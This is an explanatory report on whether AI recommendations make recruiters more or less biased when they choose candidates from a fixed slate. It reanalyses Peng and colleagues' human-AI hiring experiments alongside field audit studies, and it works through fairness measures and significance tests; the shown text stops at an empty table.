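# Does AI advice reduce or increase human bias in choosing candidates from a slate?

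## Choosing from a slate and measuring bias

A recruiter has eight profiles on a screen and may pass four of them on to the employer. An AI system recommends "select" or "do not select" for each profile. The recruiter makes the final decision and can follow all, some or none of the recommendations. Researchers call a fixed short list like this a slate. The recruiter and the AI system form a hybrid team.

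AI hiring tools initially had a reputation for objectivity, as Kaya and Bogers note in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). That reputation suffered once researchers showed that models trained on past decisions can reproduce the biases in those decisions. A common response is to leave the final choice to a person. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether this helps, because AI advice could make a biased recruiter's choices more even or an even-handed recruiter's choices more biased. Bias here means picking equally suitable candidates from different groups, such as women and men or people of different races or nationalities, at different rates, whether or not the chooser intends to.

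### Why a fixed number of places matters

With only four places, choosing one candidate means turning down another. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, modeled this kind of choice formally. In their model, a committee must choose k finalists from applicants who each have some true potential. The committee estimates that potential correctly for the majority group, but for the minority group it divides the true value by a number β greater than 1. It then chooses the k applicants with the highest estimates.

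Suppose β is 1.1, one place is left, and the two best remaining applicants have potentials of 100 and 95, with the stronger one from the marked-down group. The committee marks the 100 down to 91 and gives the place to the weaker applicant. If it could take everyone above 80, both would get in and the mark-down would make no difference. A slight preference matters only when candidates are close together, but most candidates on a pre-screened slate may well be close.

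In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), participants had to select exactly four of eight biographies, so nobody could avoid a hard choice by approving everyone. Four candidates were right for the job and four were not, with two women and two men in each group. A participant who picked the four right people would therefore select equal numbers of women and men.

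In practice, recruiters often stop reviewing candidates simply because they lack time. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed a recruitment agency employee who starts at the top of the results and stops after finding 30 qualified candidates. The next page may list just as many qualified candidates, but they never hear about the job.

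### Where bias can come from

An uneven outcome has three possible sources: who is on the slate, what the model recommends, and what the person does. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) sets out a version of this division.

A slate can be unbalanced before a recruiter chooses from it. In the American labour statistics that Peng and colleagues used, women made up 3.5 percent of plumbers. A slate of eight plumbers drawn at random would therefore include no women about three times in four, and even a recruiter with no gender preference could then choose only men. The software that assembles the slate can reduce or increase this imbalance. LinkedIn, for instance, introduced a ranking method that keeps the proportion of women on each page of a recruiter's search results the same as among all matching profiles. This changes who is on the slate but doesn't change the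 recruiter's preferences.

The other two sources of bias act on an existing slate. A model can recommend equally suitable women and men at different rates, and a person can choose them at different rates, with or without advice. To isolate the person's bias, an experimenter holds the slate fixed. Peng and colleagues wrote profiles with comparable education and experience and randomly assigned them female or male names and pronouns, so that one participant read about Dr. Mary Brown and another read the same text about Dr. Robert Brown. No model gave advice, so if participants favour one gender on such slates, neither the slate nor a model can be the reason.

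Chance still has to be ruled out. Take a slate of four women and four men, all equally good, and a chooser with no preference who picks four. The probability of picking exactly k women is

C(4, k) × C(4, 4 − k) / C(8, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. This comes to about 51 percent for two women, 23 percent for one, 23 percent for three, and 1.4 percent each for none and for four. So a recruiter who passes on three men and one woman has shown very little. It takes many slates before a preference stands out from luck.

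### Person alone, model alone, hybrid team

An experiment on the effect of advice has to compare the choices of the person alone, the model alone, and the hybrid team on the same slates. Without the person's unaided choices, nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything. The model's own choices are needed to tell whether the person in an even-handed team corrected bad advice or accepted good advice. The model also has to choose the same number of candidates as the person, so it scores all eight profiles and the four with the highest scores count as its choices.

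Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) argue for the same three-way comparison in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, mainly with judges in mind. Their design randomly assigns which cases come with advice. Random assignment is important in recruitment because recruiters who choose when to look at the recommendations may do so for harder vacancies or in particular industries. A difference in bias between advised and unadvised choices could then come from the vacancies rather than the advice.

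### The measures and their blind spots

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the truly suitable candidates on the slate whom the chooser picks. On a slate with four suitable candidates and four places, TPR equals accuracy, because for every suitable candidate the chooser leaves out, they pick an unsuitable one. Picking at random gives a TPR of 0.5 on average.

Measuring TPR requires knowing which candidates are suitable. An experimenter who built the slate knows this, but an employer sees only how the people it hired turn out, not how those it rejected would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly assigning advice gets around part of it. Applied to hiring, the argument is that the number of suitable people an employer rejected equals the number of suitable applicants minus the number of suitable people it hired.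 Nobody knows how many applicants were suitable, but randomisation makes that number the same on average with and without advice, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The employer can therefore learn whether advice reduced its errors without knowing how many it makes.

A single TPR for the whole slate does not reveal whom the chooser missed. For that there is the gender gap in TPR, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used to study software that guesses people's occupations:

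gender gap = TPR for women − TPR for men.

Negative values indicate bias in favour of men. A gap of zero closely matches what computer scientists call equality of opportunity, under which suitable people have the same chance of being selected whatever their group. De-Arteaga and colleagues also prove that a gap against an underrepresented group compounds the existing imbalance. If women are 20 percent of the suitable candidates, and TPR is 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men, women will be only about 16 percent of the suitable candidates selected.

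The gap is also an incomplete measure of bias. It is zero both for a chooser who finds every suitable candidate and for one who finds none, and it ignores what happens to unsuitable candidates. An average over several occupations can be zero for someone who favours women for one job and men for another. The gap also depends on how candidates are labelled. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) point out that accuracy measures inherit the biases in the labels they treat as correct. The same is true of TPR. If "suitable" means that a past manager gave a good rating, and that manager underrated women, choices with a gap of zero will reproduce the manager's bias.

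Outside the laboratory, researchers often fall back on the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates whom the chooser picks, suitable or not. It requires no right answer, and for the same reason it cannot show whether the choices were any good. The conditional demographic parity (CDP) ratio compares two selection rates:

CDP ratio = selection rate of women / selection rate of men, within a defined pool.

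A value of 1 means equal rates, and a value below 1 means the chooser picks women at a lower rate than men. American guidelines treat 0.8 as a rough lower limit, though Kaya and Bogers caution that this limit may not suit Europe.

What the ratio means depends on the pool. One interviewee in Kaya and Bogers's earlier paper imagined 25 qualified candidates, five of them women, and thought it normal for one in five of the people contacted to be a woman. A list of ten with two women then has a ratio of 1, because the recruiter has picked two of the five women and eight of the twenty men, which is 40% of each group. If the pool is everyone in a database, as in the Danish platform data behind one of the four views below, a low ratio could reflect either the recruiters' choices or a difference in how many women and men have the right qualifications for the vacancies.

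Conformity is the share of all profiles on the slate for which a person's choice matches the model's recommendation, right or wrong. High conformity does not prove that the person followed the advice. Two people who each pick four of eight candidates at random will agree on half the profiles on average, and two competent people choosing independently will agree on more than half. It is therefore useful to compare conformity with how often people match the same model without seeing its advice.

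### A worked example

Suppose a slate has four women and four men, and two of each are suitable. The chooser picks both suitable men, one suitable woman and one unsuitable candidate. That is three of the four suitable candidates, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.75. The TPR is 1/2 for women and 2/2 for men, so the gender gap is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The selection rates for women and men depend on the gender of the unsuitable candidate the chooser picked.

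| Measure | Unsuitable pick is a woman | Unsuitable pick is a man |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gender gap in TPR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Selection rate, women | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Selection rate, men | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| CDP ratio, pool = whole slate | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| CDP ratio, pool = suitable candidates | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the unsuitable pick is a woman, two women and two men go forward. The ratio for the whole slate is then 1, which indicates parity, even though an unsuitable woman has taken a suitable woman's place. When only suitable candidates are counted, the ratio is the women's TPR divided by the men's, and it falls to 0.5.

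The gap of −0.5 means little on a single slate. Anyone who finds exactly three of these four suitable people has missed either a woman or a man, so the gap must be −0.5 or +0.5. But an average gap even a tenth of that size over a few hundred slates would deserve attention.

### What "improves" can mean

People who say that a hybrid team improves on bias may mean that it is less biased than the person alone, or that it is less biased than the model alone. The answers can differ. Suppose the average gender gap is −0.04 for people alone, −0.20 for the model alone and −0.12 for the team. The advice has tripled the people's bias, and the people have removed two fifths of the model's. Swap the first two numbers and the advice has helped while the people have made the model's choices worse. (What counts is the size of the gap, whichever group it favours. If people lean one way and the model leans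 the other, the team can come out less biased than both.)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it human augmentation when a human-AI team does better than the person alone, and human-AI synergy when it does better than both the person and the model. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they argue that researchers should test a team against both the person alone and the model alone. Both papers are about task performance, but the same distinction applies to bias. An employer deciding whether to turn on AI recommendations should compare the team with the person alone, whereas a lawmaker who wants a human to sign off on every automated shortlist is presumably comparing the team with the model alone.

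### Four views

Researchers have arrived at four views of what AI advice does to bias in choosing from a slate:

- The effect depends on the model, so that the same people may choose with less bias beside one model and with more beside another, a view that grew out of the occupation-guessing experiment Peng and colleagues published in 2022.
- People copy biased advice, largely through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence.
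- People use advice to suit their own preferences, following it more when it agrees with what they already wanted or with their stereotypes, a habit known as selective adherence.
- Advice can make selection fairer than recruiters or the model would manage alone, as Kaya and Bogers argue from the records of a Danish job portal.

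## How biased people are without advice

Advice can reduce bias only if people are biased without it. Peng and colleagues measured gender bias without advice in a 2019 experiment with more than 4,900 American crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read eight fictional profiles for one of 14 professions and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend who needed, say, a plumber or a pediatrician.

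For each profession, 100 people saw a slate with two women, 100 saw one with four, and 100 saw one with six. The remaining participants saw slates in which the share of women either matched the real workforce or was based on how strongly news text associates the job with women. In pilot rounds, Peng and colleagues dropped any profile that people chose too often or too rarely. Each participant saw a different random assignment of names and a different order of profiles.

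### What unbiased choices look like

There are 70 ways to choose four candidates out of eight. By the formula given earlier, someone who ignores gender will choose zero, one, two, three or four women from a balanced slate with probabilities of

1/70, 16/70, 36/70, 16/70 and 1/70.

This is a hypergeometric distribution. It holds even if everyone prefers the same four profiles, because the women's names are assigned to profiles at random.

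For each profession, Peng and colleagues compared these probabilities with the choices of the 100 people who saw a balanced slate. The table shows six of the 14 professions. The p-value is the probability of counts at least this far from the expected ones if gender doesn't affect anyone's choice. OBGYNs are obstetrician-gynecologists.

| Profession | No women | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 women | Women's share of picks | p |
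|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without bias | 1.4 | 22.9 | 51.4 | 22.9 | 1.4 | 50% | |
| Plumber | 2 | 22 | 55 | 18 | 3 | 50% | 0.513 |
| Software engineer | 0 | 20 | 53 | 24 | 3 | 53% | 0.460 |
| Dermatologist | 5 | 28 | 49 | 18 | 0 | 45% | 0.013 |
| Urologist | 6 | 23 | 48 | 22 | 1 | 47% | 0.005 |
| Nanny | 0 | 18 | 40 | 35 | 7 | 58% | <0.001 |
| OBGYN | 1 | 16 | 40 | 27 | 16 | 60% | <0.001 |

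In ten of the 14 professions, including plumbing and software engineering, the choices showed no detectable bias. Participants favoured women as OBGYNs and nannies, and men as urologists and dermatologists. The OBGYN result is unlikely to be due to chance, since 16 people chose four women and only 1.4 would be expected to if they chose at random. The urologist result is much weaker because it depends almost entirely on six people who chose no women, and a p-value of 0.005 or lower would occur by chance at least once in 14 tests about 7 percent of the time.

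People may also be somewhat biased even when a study detects no bias. With 100 people making four picks each, chance can easily move the women's share of picks by nearly 4 percentage points in either direction. If women got 54 percent of the picks, people chose 54 percent of the women they saw and 46 percent of the men, so a gap of about 7 points between the two selection rates could be due to chance.

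### What a balanced slate changes

Peng and colleagues conclude that balancing the slate corrects bias in many professions, but it mostly corrects the shortage of women on the list. For seven professions, including plumbers, neurologists and software engineers, participants showed no detectable bias on any of the three slates. They chose women roughly in proportion to how many they saw, so putting more women on the slate got more women chosen without changing anyone's preferences. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that balancing slates is often impossible in practice, because there aren't enough female plumbers, for example, to fill half of every slate.

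No mix of candidates, balanced or not, removed the preference for female OBGYNs and nannies, which came mostly from female participants.

Some preferences appeared only on unbalanced slates. When six of the eight candidates were women, male participants chose fewer female dermatologists and urologists than expected by chance. When only two were women, male participants chose more female OBGYNs and physicians than expected. Peng and colleagues suggest that people wanted to make up for the scarcity of one gender. But female participants did the opposite with urologists, choosing too few women when only two were on the slate. Also, 14 professions, three slates and two genders of participant make 84 comparisons, and about four of those should fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

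### When opposite preferences cancel out

For some professions, male and female participants had opposite gender biases, so their combined results looked unbiased. Suppose 50 women and 50 men each choose four candidates from a slate of four women and four men. If the female participants choose an average of 2.3 women and the male participants choose an average of 1.7, the overall average is 2. Yet the female participants select female candidates at a rate 15 percentage points higher than male candidates, and the male participants do the reverse.

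An even total does not protect an applicant from bias, because one recruiter usually judges the profile. AI advice that moved everyone slightly towards women would make these men's choices more even and these women's choices less even. An experimenter who looked only at the total would conclude that the advice had biased an unbiased group.

### Does bias disappear for the top pick?

Peng and colleagues also report that people rarely show bias in their first choice but do in later ones. They suggest that people pick the best candidate on education and experience, then tire and fall back on stereotypes to fill the remaining places. This would matter to an employer who wants only one candidate, but the data don't establish it.

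Among OBGYNs, women made up 60 percent of all 400 picks and 59 percent of the 100 top picks. The p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.072, mainly because there were fewer top picks to analyze. In 100 choices, people who ignore gender would usually put a woman first about 40 to 60 times, so 59 could be due to chance. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 69 percent, so the preference among top picks could also be stronger than the 60 percent seen across all picks. If the true share were 60 percent, a test of this size would fail to detect the preference almost half the time.

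The same is true of dermatologists, where women made up 45 percent of both the top four and the top picks. For nannies, women's share fell from 58 percent of the top four to 53 percent of the top picks, but a fall of that size could be due to chance. It is still unclear whether people are less biased about their first choice.

### How employers choose

Field experiments test employers who are filling real vacancies, whereas crowd workers are not recruiters and their choices don't get anyone a job. The employers don't know they are being studied. Researchers send them invented applications with randomly assigned names, so that applications with, for example, Black-sounding and white-sounding names are equally good on average, and then count the replies each group receives.

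Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most vacancies received eight applications in four pairs, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. (Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, have since put fourteen language models through a similar test.)

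On average, companies contacted women and men equally often, but some favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between the contact rates for men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, report a second large experiment, with 36,880 applications from fictional new graduates in 2016 and 2017. About 15 percent of applications got a callback, meaning the employer showed interest. Callback rates were 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women than for white men. The gap between Black and white men was 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support jobs.

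Braun and colleagues think the gaps grow where employers have to rely on judgement, because leadership is harder to verify from a résumé than, say, a certificate. To test this, they added qualifications to some résumés at random. In jobs that leave less to judgement, a sales internship, or a combination of programming and data skills, narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points. In jobs that depend more on judgement, the same qualifications did not narrow it. The employers' jobs were not assigned at random, so another difference between the two kinds of job could explain this.

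Gender bias depends heavily on the occupation. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American field experiments with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall. But men received about half as many callbacks as women for nursing jobs and about a quarter fewer for administrative jobs. Men seemed to have an advantage in engineering and law, though there was too little data to be sure, and callbacks in information technology were close to even. Park and Oh detected the advantage for women in female-dominated jobs among white applicants but not among Black applicants.

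Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, found the same pattern in 57 experiments from many countries. They fitted a straight line to the results:

women's callback rate − men's callback rate ≈ −3.0 + 8.15 × (share of women in the occupation),

in percentage points. The line predicts that women will be 3 points behind in an occupation with no women and 5 points ahead in one with only women. Single experiments usually miss this. Of the 37 that covered enough occupations to estimate a slope, only seven found a significant one.

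Studies disagree somewhat about male-dominated jobs. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023), a meta-analysis of 85 field experiments from 1976 to 2020, concludes that bias against women in male-typed and mixed jobs had vanished or slightly reversed by 2009, while bias against men in female-typed jobs stayed the same. Galos and Coppock let the overall level of bias vary by year but fitted one slope between bias and a job's gender balance for the whole period, so older experiments may make their estimates exaggerate recent bias against women in male-dominated jobs. If so, employers are rather like Peng and colleagues' participants, who showed little bias when choosing software engineers but preferred women as nannies.

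Field experiments measure who gets a reply, not who gets the job. Software may also have screened the applications first, so an employer's reply may not reflect a person's unaided choice. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the suppliers of companies' hiring websites. This suggests that screening software doesn't explain why some companies discriminate more than others, though software could still have made some of the decisions.

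### Why participants may look fairer than employers

Laboratory and field results differ most clearly for race. Employers preferred white names in both large field experiments, but participants in a 2025 résumé experiment selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice.

One possible reason is social desirability, the wish to give answers others will approve of. Participants who suspect a study is about discrimination may take care to choose evenly. Peng and colleagues' participants readily explained that a friend would want a female OBGYN but were less willing to say that a friend would want a male urologist. If people hide the preferences they consider unacceptable, an experiment will mainly detect the acceptable ones.

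Low stakes could also hide bias. Someone who wants to finish a 10-minute task may pick almost at random, and random picks favor no group on average. If 30 percent of participants picked at random, a 10-point gap among the rest would appear as a 7-point gap across all participants.

The profiles may reduce bias or make it easier to detect. Eight carefully matched biographies leave less to guess about ability than a thin résumé does, and stereotypes can influence those guesses. A researcher interviewed in Knowledge at Wharton's *Uncovering Hiring Bias* notes that some employers spend 30 seconds on a résumé. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's model implies that a slight preference matters most when candidates are nearly equal, so matched profiles should expose it.

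Alternatively, the participants may be no fairer than employers, and the experiments may be too small to show it. In Kline and colleagues' data, America's biggest employers contacted Black applicants at 0.92 times the rate for white applicants. With 100 balanced slates, a ratio has to be about 0.86 or lower to be distinguishable from chance. A bias as large as the employers' could therefore go unnoticed in any one of Peng and colleagues' professions.

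Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 applications to German employers and eight weeks later asked the same employers to judge similar applicants in a survey. The survey answers did not match the employers' actual behaviour well, even after excluding people who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort. Pickett (2025) objects that the two tests used different names, photographs and applicant stories, so the mismatch may come from the materials. Forster and Neugebauer (2025), in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, stand by their warning about such surveys. Hypothetical choices are not always misleading, though. In a provisional analysis of survey experiments, Galos and Coppock found that bias again followed the share of women in the occupation.

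Researchers can also give employers a reason to answer honestly. Knowledge at Wharton describes a method in which employers rate résumés they know are invented, and researchers use the ratings to match the employers with real students looking for jobs. An employer who hides a preference gets worse matches. The ratings therefore have real consequences, but employers still know that researchers will see them.

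## The view that the effect depends on the model

The main evidence for this view is an occupation-guessing experiment that Peng and colleagues published in 2022. They showed people the same slates with advice from different models and concluded that a neural network reduced people's gender bias while a simpler model increased it. Their results are fairly good evidence that the two models affected bias differently, but much weaker evidence that the neural network made people less biased than they were without advice.

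### The slates

Peng and colleagues took their candidates from 397,907 short professional biographies of real people, which they collected from the web. The first sentence of each biography gave the person's name and occupation. They used this sentence to determine the right answer and removed it before any participant or model saw the text. They also removed names from the rest of the text as far as they could, although the sample slate in their paper still mentions an "Ebrahim". They kept the pronouns, so participants could usually tell whether a biography described a woman or a man.

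From 28 occupations, Peng and colleagues chose three pairs that their models often confused: attorneys and paralegals, surgeons and physicians, and professors and teachers. Each pair gave two tasks. For the first pair, participants looked for paralegals among attorneys in one task and for attorneys among paralegals in the other.

They made 200 gender-balanced slates, as described earlier, for each of the six tasks. Each slate had four biographies from the target occupation and four from the other one. A candidate counted as "suitable" if they actually had the target occupation. Nobody had to judge who would make the best paralegal, though that judgment is closer to what a recruiter does.

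The participants were American crowd workers. Some chose without advice. The others saw, beside each biography, a recommendation from a random picker, a bag-of-words model or a neural network. The screen was the same in all three cases. Participants were told that the recommendations came from an AI and that they were free to disregard them, and they saw no explanation or level of confidence. The models could therefore affect choices only through which four biographies they recommended.

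The paper gives two different sizes for the experiment. It mentions 1,600 completed slates per condition, but six tasks with 200 slates each make 1,200. The lower figure is probably right, because the public release of the data, Microsoft's *Hybrid Hiring* (2024), contains 38,400 judgements, which equals four conditions times 1,200 slates times eight biographies.

### What the models learned from pronouns

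The bag-of-words model has a list of weights for each occupation, one for every word. To judge whether a biography belongs to a paralegal, it adds up the paralegal weights of the words in the text and converts the total s into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The model recommends the four biographies with the highest probabilities. The neural network passes the text through a layer of intermediate units before producing a probability, so the effect of one word can depend on the other words present.

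Both models learned from about 259,000 biographies in which women and men were unevenly spread across occupations. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) gives the gender split by occupation for a similar collection. These figures show how much a pronoun helps a model tell two occupations apart. The last column is the factor by which the odds of the first occupation rise when "he" becomes "she" and nothing else is known.

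| Pair | Women in the first | Women in the second | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal or attorney | 85% | 38% | 9.1 |
| Physician or surgeon | 49% | 15% | 5.6 |
| Teacher or professor | 60% | 45% | 1.8 |

Pronouns don't help identify a person's occupation on the experiment's slates, because half of the people in each occupation are women. A model that still relies on them will miss male paralegals and female surgeons. Both models leaned in the direction expected from the table in all six tasks, and the bag-of-words model leaned furthest on paralegals and surgeons.

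### Accuracy

The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) for each task, which would average 0.5 for random picks.

| Task | Person alone | Person + random | Person + network | Person + bag-of-words | Network alone | Bag-of-words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Paralegal | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Physician | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
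| Surgeon | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Professor | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Teacher | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Without advice, people did only slightly better than chance, and they were close to guessing on physicians and teachers. Advice from either trained model significantly improved their accuracy in every task (p < 0.01), while random advice did not significantly reduce it.

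In every case, people advised by a model were much less accurate than the model alone. With the neural network's help, people found 68 percent of the surgeons, but they would have found 89 percent by copying its recommendations. People did better with the bag-of-words model than with the network in all six tasks, even though the network was more accurate on attorneys, paralegals and surgeons. They followed the bag-of-words model more often.

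Recruiters who know an occupation well would presumably start from a higher TPR than these participants did. They would have less to gain from the advice and perhaps more confidence to reject it.

### The gender gaps

The next table shows the gender gaps in TPR. Negative values favour men, and an asterisk marks a gap that differs significantly from zero (p < 0.01).

| Task | Person alone | Person + random | Person + network | Person + bag-of-words | Network alone | Bag-of-words alone |
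|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Paralegal | 0.09* | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15* | 0.11* | 0.23* |
| Physician | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09* | 0.05 |
| Surgeon | −0.06 | −0.13* | −0.03 | −0.16* | −0.07* | −0.16* |
| Professor | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Teacher | 0.10* | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Without advice, people found significantly more of the female paralegals and teachers than of the male ones. With the neural network's advice, the paralegal gap fell from 0.09 to 0.03 and the teacher gap from 0.10 to 0.02, and no significant gap remained in any task. With the bag-of-words model's advice, the paralegal gap grew to 0.15, and the surgeon gap, which favoured men, widened from −0.06 to −0.16 and became significant. Peng and colleagues conclude that the network mitigated bias and that the bag-of-words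 model seemed to induce it.

A gender gap on these slates could arise without prejudice because each biography kept its subject's real gender. In their 2019 experiment, Peng and colleagues instead randomly assigned names and pronouns to profiles. If the female teachers here wrote more about their classrooms than the male teachers, an impartial participant would identify more of the women as teachers. Comparing conditions avoids most of this problem because everyone saw the same slates.

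Accuracy can still affect the comparison, because anyone who finds all four suitable candidates has a gap of zero. Good advice may therefore shrink a gap merely by making people more accurate. Peng and colleagues argue that the network did more than this in the surgeon task, because the team's gap was smaller than they expected from the person's and the network's separate gaps. But the gap in that task changed only from −0.06 to −0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

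### Was the neural network unbiased?

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to an unbiased network mitigating people's bias. They write that the network on its own had no significant bias in any occupation, but their table marks its gap as significant in three of the six, favouring female paralegals (0.11), female physicians (0.09) and male surgeons (−0.07). The statement is true of people who had the network's advice, so the two columns may have been mixed up.

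For paralegals, the network favoured women slightly more than unaided people did, yet people who saw its advice had a smaller gender gap than either. Copying alone cannot explain this. Perhaps the advice made people think harder, or they followed it on some biographies and corrected it on others. The result could also be due to chance.

Unaided people were significantly biased on two occupations. The network's gap was much smaller than theirs on only one of these, teachers (0.03 for the network and 0.10 for people).

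### Did the gaps change?

Peng and colleagues tested whether each gap differed from zero, but they do not report a test of whether advice changed a gap. A gap can stop being significant after a small change that could easily be due to chance, so the asterisks alone cannot show that the network helped.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, illustrates the problem with two experiments of the same size. Most researchers would read the first experiment's p-value of 0.005 as strong evidence and the second's p-value of 0.2 as no evidence. The first result is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.3. The difference between the results has a standard error √2 times as large as that of each result, so it is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero, which is not significant.

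The mistake is common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex. In 111 of them, the researchers tested females and males separately and treated the different p-values as evidence of a sex difference.

A rough version of the missing test is possible from the published tables. Each slate has two suitable women and two suitable men. If a participant finds each of them independently with probability TPR, the variance of the gap on one slate is TPR × (1 − TPR). The standard error of the average gap over 200 slates is then

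√(TPR × (1 − TPR) / 200).

For a TPR of 0.6 this is about 0.035. The formula is crude, but it correctly predicts which of the 42 gaps in Peng and colleagues' full table are significant at p < 0.01. The standard error of the difference between two gaps is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Comparison | Gaps | Difference | Standard error | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
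| Paralegal, alone and with network | 0.09, 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.048 | 0.21 |
| Teacher, alone and with network | 0.10, 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| Surgeon, alone and with bag-of-words | −0.06, −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.046 | 0.03 |
| Teacher, alone and with random | 0.10, 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| Surgeon, alone and with random | −0.06, −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.049 | 0.15 |

Neither of the improvements credited to the neural network is clearly distinguishable from chance. The increase in the surgeon gap with the bag-of-words model is better supported. But three advisers and six tasks make 18 such comparisons, and about one of them should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

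These p-values treat the conditions as independent, although different people judged the same slates. If the women are easier for everyone to find on some slates, the uncertainty is smaller than the p-values imply. For the change to reach p = 0.05, the gaps on individual slates would need a correlation between conditions of about 0.3 for teachers and about 0.6 for paralegals. A correlation of 0.6 seems high for people who find only 60–70% of the right candidates.

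The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real improvement. If the network reduced a gap by 0.07, a test with 200 slates would miss the reduction about two-thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require more than 700 slates per task.

Since Microsoft has released the individual judgements, anyone can replace this approximation with a proper test that compares conditions slate by slate.

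### What random advice did

The random picker chose its four biographies without regard to gender or occupation. Its gaps ranged from −0.04 to 0.04, which shows roughly how large a gap chance alone can produce over 200 slates.

People who saw recommendations containing no information had a teacher gap of 0.03, down from 0.10. With the neural network's advice, the gap fell to 0.02. Because the two drops are nearly the same, the second is poor evidence that the content of the network's advice helped. Peng and colleagues note the similarity and suggest that people may reflect more on their own choices when they can't make sense of the recommendations.

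The surgeon task does not fit this suggestion, because the gap there went from −0.06 without advice to a significant −0.13 with random advice. Random advice would therefore have to reduce bias in one task and increase it in another. Copying every random recommendation would have given a gap of only −0.04. A simpler explanation is that both changes are largely due to chance. If so, the similar changes with the network's advice could be too.

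### Comparing the two models directly

For the effect to depend on the model, people must choose differently with one model than with the other, but neither model has to improve on unaided choice. The same approximation can test for this difference.

| Task | Gap with network | Gap with bag-of-words | Difference | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Paralegal | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
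| Physician | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Surgeon | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.13 | 0.004 |
| Professor | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Teacher | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Two of the six differences have p-values below 0.01, which would happen by chance in only about one in 700 experiments. Both are in the two tasks where the bag-of-words model was most biased, and both are in the direction of its bias. So these two models probably affected people differently, at least for paralegals and surgeons.

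Peng and colleagues trained one neural network and one bag-of-words model, so their results don't show that neural networks are fairer advisers in general. With many slates, we can say with some confidence how these two models differ, but not how much two neural networks would differ from each other. A second network with other settings or another training sample might have been more biased on surgeons than this bag-of-words model was. An experimenter would need several models of each type to attribute the difference to the type of model.

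An employer could not choose between current products on this basis, because both models date from 2019 and are very simple. The network had a single layer and was trained only to assign biographies to 28 occupations, whereas current hiring tools can use language models trained on vast amounts of other text.

### When the algorithm changes the order

Some experiments test this directly by varying the algorithm. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, used profiles from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for odd jobs. They asked 1,079 crowd workers to rank their top four of ten candidates for each of three jobs. Every slate had seven men and three women.

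The advice was the order of the list. Participants read that a computer had ranked the candidates using full résumés, which they could not see. Some saw TaskRabbit's own order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half, some saw a random order, and some saw an order from a fairness algorithm that put the women second, fourth and sixth. The table shows women's share of the picks, where 30 percent would be proportional because women made up 30 percent of each slate.

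| Job | Picks | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
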